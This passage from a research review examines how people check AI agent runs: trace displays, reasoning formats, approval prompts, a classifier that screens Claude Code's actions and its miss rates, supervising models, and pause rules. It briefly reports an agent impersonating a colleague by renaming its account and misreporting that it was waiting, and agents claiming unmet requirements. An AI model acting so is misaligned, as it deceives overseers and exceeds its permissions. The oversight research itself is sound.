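The averages imply that people judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new display. The difference came from two more right answers that people accepted. They recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both cases, so the new display did not help them catch more errors in this sample.

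However, the new display may have removed a useful warning. With the ordinary trace, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so they could have used their doubts to decide what to recheck. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both cases.

The green ticks may be one reason. The researchers based the lists on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. A real product built on the agent's reports would have the same fault, but one with an independent checker might not. The researchers also point out that people could use a browser and many did the task themselves, which may have evened out any difference between the displays.

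### Faster answers to questions about a run

Displays appear much more helpful in tests that ask people to look things up. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. Opening a desk shows a feed of the agent's activity, a timeline, its files and its terminal. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs, using AgentGUI for one and the agent's standard dashboard for the other. They averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. Their accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, although one dashboard score of 50% accounts for part of that gap.

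The quiz had questions on topics such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced, and it included directions to the relevant information. Zhao and colleagues describe the quiz as a test of comprehension and information lookup, and their results support using it that way.

The experiment by Yan and colleagues comes somewhat closer to testing error detection, because some of its ten questions were about where a run had gone wrong or why. People answered 95% of questions correctly with the graphic display, VibeTrace, and 76% with the coding agent's ordinary terminal log. They took 44 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 100 with the log. Each person answered five questions with each display, so the gain in accuracy is about one more right answer per person.

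VibeTrace marks failed steps in red. In one example from the researchers, a user noticed three red steps in a long run and worked out that the agent had no permission to write files. The red marks help with visible failures, but the mistake at step 9 of the invented repair would not have one, because the agent read the settings file successfully.

Two other tests provide weaker evidence. Five people who used *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), which draws a coding agent's run as a graph, answered 21 of 25 questions correctly, but they had all practised on a command-line viewer first. In *Graph of Trace* (2026), experts rated a live graph of a scientific agent's work 4.43 for interpretability and raw logs and code 2.51 for usability. The ratings measure different qualities, and nobody had to find an error.

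### Returning to a run that lasted for hours

An overnight run poses a different problem, because the person comes back to hundreds of papers, plots and reports. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers about how long their agents usually ran and how long it took them to make sense of the results.

| Typical length of a run | People | Time spent making sense of it |
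|---|---|---|
| 5 to 30 minutes | 1 | 30 minutes to 1 hour |
| Up to 4 hours | 5 | 30 minutes to 3 hours |
| Up to 8 hours | 4 | 30 minutes to 2 hours or more |
| Up to 19 hours or more | 2 | 2 hours or more |

The time people spend reviewing an agent's work seems to rise much more slowly than the agent's run time. The person with the shortest runs spent longer reviewing the results than the agent had spent producing them, while those with the longest runs may have spent a small fraction of the agent's time. These are rough estimates from 12 people, but they fit the habits reported in a later experiment, where 13 of 14 researchers said they skimmed an agent's output for what looked important and only two said they read it from beginning to end.

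Some interviewees had caught serious errors by luck. One happened to notice that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. Another knew the subject well enough to find a result suspicious, and then found a single faulty condition in the code that invalidated the whole experiment.

Atlas draws a run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. In the later experiment, the 14 researchers each reviewed two runs on topics they chose, one with Atlas and one with an ordinary chat window and file viewer. The runs had taken an average of 84 minutes, and the researchers had about 20 minutes to review each. The median rating for how well they could see the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. The median workload, on a scale from 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it.

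The ordinary log contained the same ruled-out and postponed directions, but people rarely found them there. So a display can change what people notice without adding any information. However, Suh and colleagues say their ratings do not show better verification. The best sign that Atlas might help people notice errors comes from a week in which six participants used it for their own work. One had concluded from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to obtain the data.

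A tree of decisions contains only the options the agent considered. In the invented repair, the agent never considered opening checkout.py, so that file would not appear as a branch.

### Displays of a model's reasoning

Researchers have also tested ways of presenting the written reasoning behind a single answer. These experiments are larger and better controlled than those on agents, but they use much shorter traces.

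One study found a clear benefit for error detection. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to check solutions to school mathematics problems and point out the faulty step. Each person checked ten solutions of four to seven steps in one of four formats. The error detection rate was 73.5% with plain text and 85.6% with an interactive graph. People were also slightly faster with the graph, taking 58 seconds rather than 65. The other two interactive formats fell in between.

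This shows that a display can help people find errors, at least in favourable conditions. People knew they were looking for faulty steps, and 450 of the 500 solutions in the researchers' collection contained an error. The display also kept the problem statement beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour in both, so if the solution used the wrong number, the right one was on the same screen. A reviewer of the invented repair can't make that kind of comparison, because the trace doesn't include the contents of checkout.py.

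*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) found that more structure can also make errors harder to find. The study showed 50 people reasoning in six formats, including plain step-by-step text, a plan followed by its execution, and a problem divided into smaller ones. Some of the traces contained one planted error. People preferred the plans and the divided problems but were better at finding and locating errors in the plain text. They also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often in the formats they preferred. Those formats therefore made people worse at telling correct reasoning from flawed reasoning, beyond any change in how willing they were to object. People also reported high trust in the preferred formats and little wish to check them.

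The two results may differ because the studies changed different things. Zhou and colleagues kept the same reasoning and made each step easier to compare with the problem. Lim and colleagues had a model write new reasoning for each format, so a plan or a set of subproblems added text to read. Helping people compare a claim with its evidence may matter more than structuring the reasoning neatly.

### More trust without better answers

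Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested whether people benefit from seeing an AI model's reasoning at all. They registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed results from 559 people, who each solved ten problems like those on the American law school entrance test with the model's help. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw its full reasoning before they could reveal the answer, and the third saw a summary of the reasoning with the answer. The researchers chose problems so that the model was right on exactly half of them, which meant that anyone who always copied it would score 5 out of 10.

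| Measure | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Confidence in each answer, out of 100 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

Seeing the summary raised people's trust but did not help them solve more problems. Seeing the full reasoning also raised trust, and people in that group performed worse. However, they used a different model, because the model used in the other two conditions did not reveal its full reasoning. Both models scored 5, but the wording of their reasoning may have differed in more than length.

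All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. Their confidence in individual answers was also a poor guide to which ones were right. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the person was more confident in the right one only 56% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

How people used the reasoning probably matters as much as its format. Among those who saw the full reasoning, about a third relied mainly on the model for answers, and about a fifth worked out their own answer before comparing it with the model's. More than a quarter of those who saw the summary also worked out their own answer before comparing.

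### The tests side by side

| Test | Task | Baseline | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, controlled test, 12 people | Judge answers from a web agent | Ordinary trace | Detect errors | 73% to 77% correct; more confidence in missed errors |
| Zhao and colleagues, 8 people | Answer questions about research runs | Agent's dashboard | Look up information | 145 to 90 seconds; 80% to 93% correct |
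| Yan and colleagues, 20 people | Answer questions about coding runs | Terminal log | Look up information and locate announced errors | 100 to 44 seconds; 76% to 95% correct |
| *Graphectory Viewer*, 5 people | Answer questions about coding runs | Command-line viewer | Look up information | 84% correct with the graph |
| Suh and colleagues, 14 people | Review long research runs | Chat and file viewer | Rate their own understanding | Higher ratings; less reported workload |
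| Zhou and colleagues, 125 people | Check mathematics solutions | Plain text | Detect and locate errors | 73.5% to 85.6% detected |
| Lim and colleagues, 50 people | Check reasoning on three kinds of problem | Six formats compared | Detect and locate errors | Plain text better than the preferred formats |
| Fernandes and colleagues, 559 people | Solve logic problems with an AI | Answer only | Solve problems despite wrong AI answers | No gain from a summary; more trust |

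Only one test in the table measures error detection on whole agent runs, and it is among the smallest tests. The large improvements on agent traces all come from tests that gave participants the question.

### Why a question is easier than an unannounced error

A reader who is given a question knows what to look for. Asked "Why did the agent open weekly.py?", they can go to step 15 of the invented repair and stop once they have the reason. If the question is multiple-choice, the right explanation is already listed and they only have to pick it out. Someone reviewing a run without a question has to decide which steps deserve attention, work out what a correct step would have looked like, and judge when they have checked enough. They may also need evidence that isn't in the trace, which people in the experiment with silent defects often never produced.

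A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. To find an error in a trace, the reviewer has to examine the right step and also recognise the error there:

chance of finding the error = chance of examining the step × chance of recognising the error

A reviewer who examines 6 of 24 steps, chosen at random, and recognises 80% of the errors in those steps would find 20% of all errors. If a clearer display raised recognition to 95%, scores would rise from 80% to 95% in a test whose questions direct people to the step containing the error. In ordinary review, the share of errors found would rise only from 20% to 24%. A display that led the reviewer to examine 12 steps, without making any of them clearer, would raise that share to 40%.

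These invented figures suggest that a display for finding errors should be judged mainly by where it directs people's attention, although real reviewers don't choose steps at random. A dashboard such as ParallelPilot, which points to agents that need help, does little by that standard.

Even the controlled test on web agents was easier than ordinary review in one respect. It asked people directly whether each answer was correct, and half of the answers were wrong. People miss more errors when errors are rare.

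### Why a reasonable-looking process reassures people

Some people accepted the web agent's wrong answers because its process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Comparing the agent's process with one's own can still be useful. Other participants caught errors because the process lacked a step they would have taken, and one said that a path different from their own was a signal to check again.

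The trouble is that a capable agent usually works in a reasonable way even when it is wrong. Suppose 70% of an agent's runs are correct, and that the process looks reasonable in 80% of the correct runs and 60% of the faulty ones. On seeing a reasonable process, the reviewer should raise their estimate that the run is correct from 70% to 76%:

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.76

That change is small, and it would be even smaller if an agent's faulty runs looked as sensible as its correct ones. A reviewer who goes from 70% confident to nearly certain has treated weak evidence as strong. As agents get better at planning, a sensible plan should become a weaker sign that the result is right, though none of these experiments tested that.

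A high-level view makes this worse by leaving out where the execution went wrong. In the aquarium task, a flowchart might show "find ticket prices", "find membership price" and "compare". All three steps are sensible, but one of the prices was a guess. One participant said the flowchart could reveal an error only if an overall assumption was wrong.

People also tend to check what is easy to check. In the controlled test, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw participants redo the arithmetic or confirm that a screenshot matched the text, but miss an error elsewhere. A successful check is a good reason to trust that item, but people may trust the whole answer because of it. One participant said they could check individual facts but could not tell whether the agent had searched everywhere it should have.

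Lists of requirements and assumptions could help with this, depending on which list an item is in. In the invented repair, the claim that order times are in UTC could appear as a requirement, "Order times handled as UTC", with a green tick, or as an assumption, "Order times are in UTC; source: a setting for log files." A reader would take the tick to mean that the matter is settled, but could question the assumption. In the second experiment, six people praised the list of assumptions and two used it to find errors. Nobody has yet tested the two lists separately, so the assumptions may have helped while the ticks did harm.

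Participants also asked to see what the agent had looked for and failed to find, and which sources it had never tried. A note that the agent never opened checkout.py would be an example, but the software would need a way to determine which omissions matter.

### Whether smooth presentation hides faults

Readers might miss a weak step in a well-written summary, much as viewers miss cuts in a film with continuity editing, because nothing prompts them to stop there. This comparison is an inference, since the film experiments measured whether people noticed edits, and no trace experiment varied how smoothly the text read while keeping its facts the same.

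The best indirect support comes from Fernandes and colleagues, who asked people how interesting and enjoyable the interaction had been. Those who enjoyed it more overestimated their scores by more. Once the researchers controlled for enjoyment, trust in the AI no longer predicted overestimation. They think people who find an explanation easy to read take that as evidence that they have understood the problem. However, people gave these ratings after finishing the problems, so believing they had done well may have made them enjoy the interaction more.

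In the mathematics experiment by Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, people caught the most errors in the format they found clearest, so ease of reading does not always hide errors. It more likely helps when the display puts a claim next to its evidence, and hurts when the display hides that evidence is missing.

A fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers would take recorded runs, half of them sound and half with one planted error, and present each as either flowing prose or a list of the same facts. Some errors would be within a step, such as a wrong number, and others between steps, such as a conclusion that the evidence does not support. People would judge each run without knowing how many were faulty, rate their confidence and answer questions about what the agent had done. If the comparison with film holds, the prose should help people follow the run but make them miss more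 errors, especially those between steps.

The experiment would need far more people than most of those above. In the controlled test, people found 54% of errors. Even if every judgement were independent, researchers would need about 140 judgements of faulty runs for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a change to 70%, compared with the 24 in that test.

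## When the agent should pause, ask or slow down

A display that points to a mistaken step helps only if the person can check that step before the agent builds on the mistake or does something irreversible. The agent can pause to give the person time to check, but every pause takes some of the person's attention and delays the work.

### Breaks in films and lessons

Where a break falls can matter a great deal. In *Temporal Accent Structure and the Remembering of Filmed Narratives*, Boltz (1992) showed 100 students one of two 40- to 45-minute instalments of a television spy series. Some students saw no commercials. The others had three or six commercial breaks of just over two minutes, either between major parts of the story or in the middle of a scene.

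Students whose breaks fell between parts later recalled much more of the story than those whose breaks fell within scenes, by about 2.2 standard deviations (calculated from the reported statistics). For the scenes around the major boundaries, students with six breaks between parts recalled 96%, those with no breaks 60%, and those with six breaks within scenes 37%. Going from three breaks to six improved overall recall when the breaks fell between parts and reduced it when they fell within scenes.

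Much shorter pauses have smaller effects. In *Effects of cues to event segmentation on subsequent memory*, Gold, Zacks and Flores (2017) showed younger and older adults films of everyday activities, each about six minutes long. At each event boundary, the film slowed, then froze for a second while a bell rang. Afterwards, people saw a short review made of the frozen pictures.

In the first experiment, with 98 people, viewers recalled 37% of the actions at boundaries when the film had these cues and 27% when it did not, a difference of 0.58 standard deviations. In the second, with 80 people, the figures were 36% and 28%, a difference of 0.49. Overall recall improved less, by 0.17 and 0.29 standard deviations. Recognition of pictures improved in the first experiment but not reliably in the second.

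Cues in the middle of events did no harm in these experiments, unlike Boltz's badly placed commercials. This is probably because a one-second freeze doesn't give people anything else to think about, while two minutes of advertising does. If so, a display can safely mark or slow a step at almost any point, but designers should be more careful about where it sends the person to other work.

*Applying the segmenting principle to online geography slideshow lessons* (Mayer, Howarth and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2001 teaching experiment by Mayer and Chandler that used a 140-second animation about lightning. One group watched it without a break, and the other decided when to continue by pressing a button after each of 16 segments. The second group scored more than one standard deviation higher on questions that required them to apply what they had learned.

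Later estimates are lower. Mayer and colleagues found a gain of 0.34 standard deviations in an experiment with 196 students. *Using commonly-available technologies to create online multimedia lessons* summarises a meta-analysis by Rey and colleagues (2019) of 56 studies with 7,713 people. Dividing lessons into segments improved memory by 0.32 standard deviations and the ability to apply the material by 0.36. People also spent 0.92 standard deviations longer on the divided lessons, so some of the benefit may come from the extra time. The benefits also appeared when the system set the pace.

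These experiments suggest that pausing at event boundaries can help people follow and remember a run. None of them tested whether a pause helps people notice a mistake.

### A good moment for the agent and for the person

A person busy with another task has event boundaries in that task too. Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, found that people felt less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications came at a natural break in their task rather than immediately. Their software detected these breaks reasonably well but was less good at telling large breaks from small ones.

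Suppose an agent finishes its investigation, which is a good place to stop, while the developer is halfway through an email. The agent could pause immediately and hold its question until the developer sends the email. This delays the agent a little but interrupts neither task partway through. An agent that is about to delete data should also wait, but a warning that something is already going wrong should interrupt the developer at once.

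### Approval prompts and auto mode

Many agents decide when to pause based on the type of action rather than the structure of the task. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

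If 93% of requests are sound, a careful person would approve about that share, so the 93% approval rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive. It also doesn't show whether the 7% they refuse are the ones they should refuse. To measure approval fatigue, researchers would need to plant harmful requests and see whether people catch fewer of them as they answer more prompts.

Auto mode gives most of these decisions to software, which sorts actions into three tiers:

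1. Actions that only read or search go ahead without a check, as do actions the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode suspends any permissions that would let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. Changes to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them later.
3. A language model checks everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

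The checking model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it decides to block, it considers the action again, this time reasoning in writing. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or what the tools returned. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the checking model to approve an action.

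When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. It stops and alerts the person only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, so most false alarms make the agent try again without interrupting the person.

| Test of the checker | Quick decision alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
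| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the checker much less disruptive but lets through more of the dangerous actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

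Anthropic says auto mode is safer than letting the agent act without any checks, but arguably worse than carefully approving every action. It does not compare auto mode with how people actually approve actions after hundreds of prompts.

### How often people and agents stop the work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code outside the laboratory. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

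People changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent could take every action without asking | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the person interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving individual actions to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the higher interruption rate could have other explanations. Someone who approves each action can object at the approval prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. And not every interruption corrects a mistake. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

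Claude Code also stopped by itself. In 35% of these cases it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This suggests that the agent can recognise to some extent when it is unsure, but not that it stops at the right moments.

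To estimate how risky agents' actions are, the researchers used a separate sample of 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions from limited context and tended to overestimate human involvement.

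Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. Its data show that experienced users avoid such approval, which supports the claim that it slows the work. The data don't show whether those users catch as many errors as they would if they had to approve every action.

Other logs give a less favourable picture of how often agents ask. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to publish. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while people interrupted it in 4.5%. People pushed back after about 46% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

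Baumann and colleagues note that the agent stopped much less often in their data than in Anthropic's. Neither figure is a general rate, because the two groups of users differ and the definitions of a stop may differ too. But in both sets of logs, people often let the agent finish and then respond. The median turn in *SWE-chat* lasted only about 20 seconds, so people already have frequent chances to object when a turn ends. The logs can't show how many errors users missed.

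### A second model that watches the run

A second model could watch every step and call the person only when something seems wrong. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested the monitoring, but not the call to a person, in the simulated back office of an online shop. Agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Before each irreversible action, including declaring the task complete, a supervising model saw the run so far and could replace the next action, but only once per run.

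Five models each supervised the same 87 recorded runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. The supervisor could step in at an average of 17 points per run. When a supervisor replaced the agent's action, the researchers continued the run from the replacement five times. Some runs recover by themselves, so the researchers compared the success rate with the rate when the agent continued from its original action.

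The supervisors intervened in 59 to 62 of the failing runs and raised the success rate in those runs by 30.6 to 45.5 percentage points. They also intervened in one to eight of the 25 sound runs. These false alarms did little damage, because the agents usually still completed the task. Canale and Soulis subtracted five points for every intervention to account for the disruption. The size of this penalty was an assumption, but it did not affect the ranking of the supervisors.

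False alarms would matter more if each one called a person. Suppose only 5% of runs fail. Gemini 3.8 Flash intervened in 59 failing runs and two sound ones. At these rates, about 39% of its calls would be about failing runs. GPT-6 Luna intervened in all the failing runs and eight sound ones, so only 14% of its calls would be. A person who receives six needless calls for every useful one may soon treat them like approval prompts.

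Intervening earlier isn't always better. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing failures after seeing the whole run, but it was the weakest live supervisor. It often stepped in early and told the agent to read a document or an order, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterward. A person who stops an agent too early may have the same problem.

### What the rules cost over 200 steps

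The next table shows estimates of how much of a person's time six stopping rules would take during a 200-step run. At 7.2 seconds per step, the run would last 24 minutes without pauses. The estimates are based on ten seconds for each step approval and 90 seconds for any other stop. They exclude the final review, which every rule needs.

The number of stops comes from figures given earlier, with these further assumptions:

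- An event boundary occurs every 59 seconds, as in the films of household activities.
- The agent's actions are irreversible as often as those in Anthropic's sample.
- The agent asks a question in 3% of turns, and a turn has 8.7 actions, the average number of actions per prompt in *SWE-chat*.
- The second model makes at most one call and raises false alarms as often as the supervisors in *ReplayRCA*.

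| Rule | Stops | Person's time | Errors that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | 200 | 33 minutes | Steps that look sensible by themselves; steps approved out of habit |
| Stop at event boundaries | 24 | 36 minutes | Errors that the agent's report at the boundary leaves out |
| Stop before irreversible actions | 1.6 | 2.4 minutes | Faulty work that someone could undo but nobody notices |
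| Stop when the agent is unsure | 0.7 | 1 minute | Confident mistakes |
| Stop after every 50 steps | 3 | 4.5 minutes | Harmful actions between stops; errors with no visible symptom yet |
| Stop when a second model objects | 0.04 to 0.32 in a sound run, about 1 in a faulty one | 4 to 29 seconds, or 90 seconds | Errors the model can't recognise from the trace |

Approving every step takes about as long in total as stopping at event boundaries, but it splits the time into shorter pauses. In a ten-second approval, a person can read about 40 words, while a typical step adds more than 700. Reading every step in full would take ten hours. In a ninety-second stop at a boundary, a person can read about 360 words, which could be enough for a useful account of the eight or so steps since the last boundary.

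Stopping only between larger stages would take less time. People typically marked seven stages in Zheng and colleagues' coding trajectories. A run with seven stages would have six stops between them, taking nine minutes in total. But the agent would build more work on a mistake before anyone could catch it.

The time needed for stops before irreversible actions depends heavily on the job. In the simulated shop, roughly a quarter of the steps were irreversible. At that rate, a run of 200 steps would need about 50 stops and take 75 minutes of the person's time. A sensible rule would have the agent group similar actions, such as a list of refunds, so that the person could check them together.

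People who are busy elsewhere also take time to notice that the agent has stopped. A 30-second delay at each stop would add 100 minutes to a run that needed approval for every step, 12 minutes to one that stopped at event boundaries, and 90 seconds to one that stopped every 50 steps.

A limit on the number of steps is easy to enforce, but it stops the agent at arbitrary points. It works best against agents that are stuck. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A limit of 50 steps would have shortened the wait but come too late to prevent the renaming.

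Errors also tend to start long before they become visible. Across 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a 200-step run, this would put the error at step 36 and the visible failure at about step 170. A person who stopped the agent at step 50 would probably see no sign of failure and would have to look for evidence against the agent's beliefs to find the error.

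In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model did the analysis, and most of the runs were far shorter than 200 steps, so the exact figures may not apply to long coding tasks. Still, they suggest that when an agent pauses, it should present the evidence for and against its main assumptions, because a progress report alone would often look fine despite an error.

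### Where the invented repair would stop

In the invented repair of the sales report, an agent told to stop before irreversible actions would never stop, because it only reads files, edits code and runs tests. The harm would begin later, when someone deploys the new code and the shop starts producing wrong reports. A limit of 50 steps would have no effect on a 24-step run. The agent would not ask for help at step 9 either, because it treats it as certain that order times are in UTC.

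With ordinary approval prompts, the person would see the edit at step 10. They could notice that the new code labels order times as UTC, but the prompt might not show that the agent had relied on a setting for log files. Auto mode would allow the edit without a check because the file is inside the project.

When the agent declares the task complete, a supervisor like those in *ReplayRCA* could make the agent open checkout.py before finishing, even though the supervisor would not have the file's contents. In the benchmark, replacing an agent's action with one that read something it had skipped often repaired failed runs.

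The person's first good opportunity to correct the agent comes at an event boundary, after step 9, when the agent has finished its investigation but has not yet changed any code. If the agent paused there to state its assumption and name the file it had not opened, a developer who knew the shop could correct it in one sentence. The same developer would probably tell it to continue if it reported only that it had found the cause.
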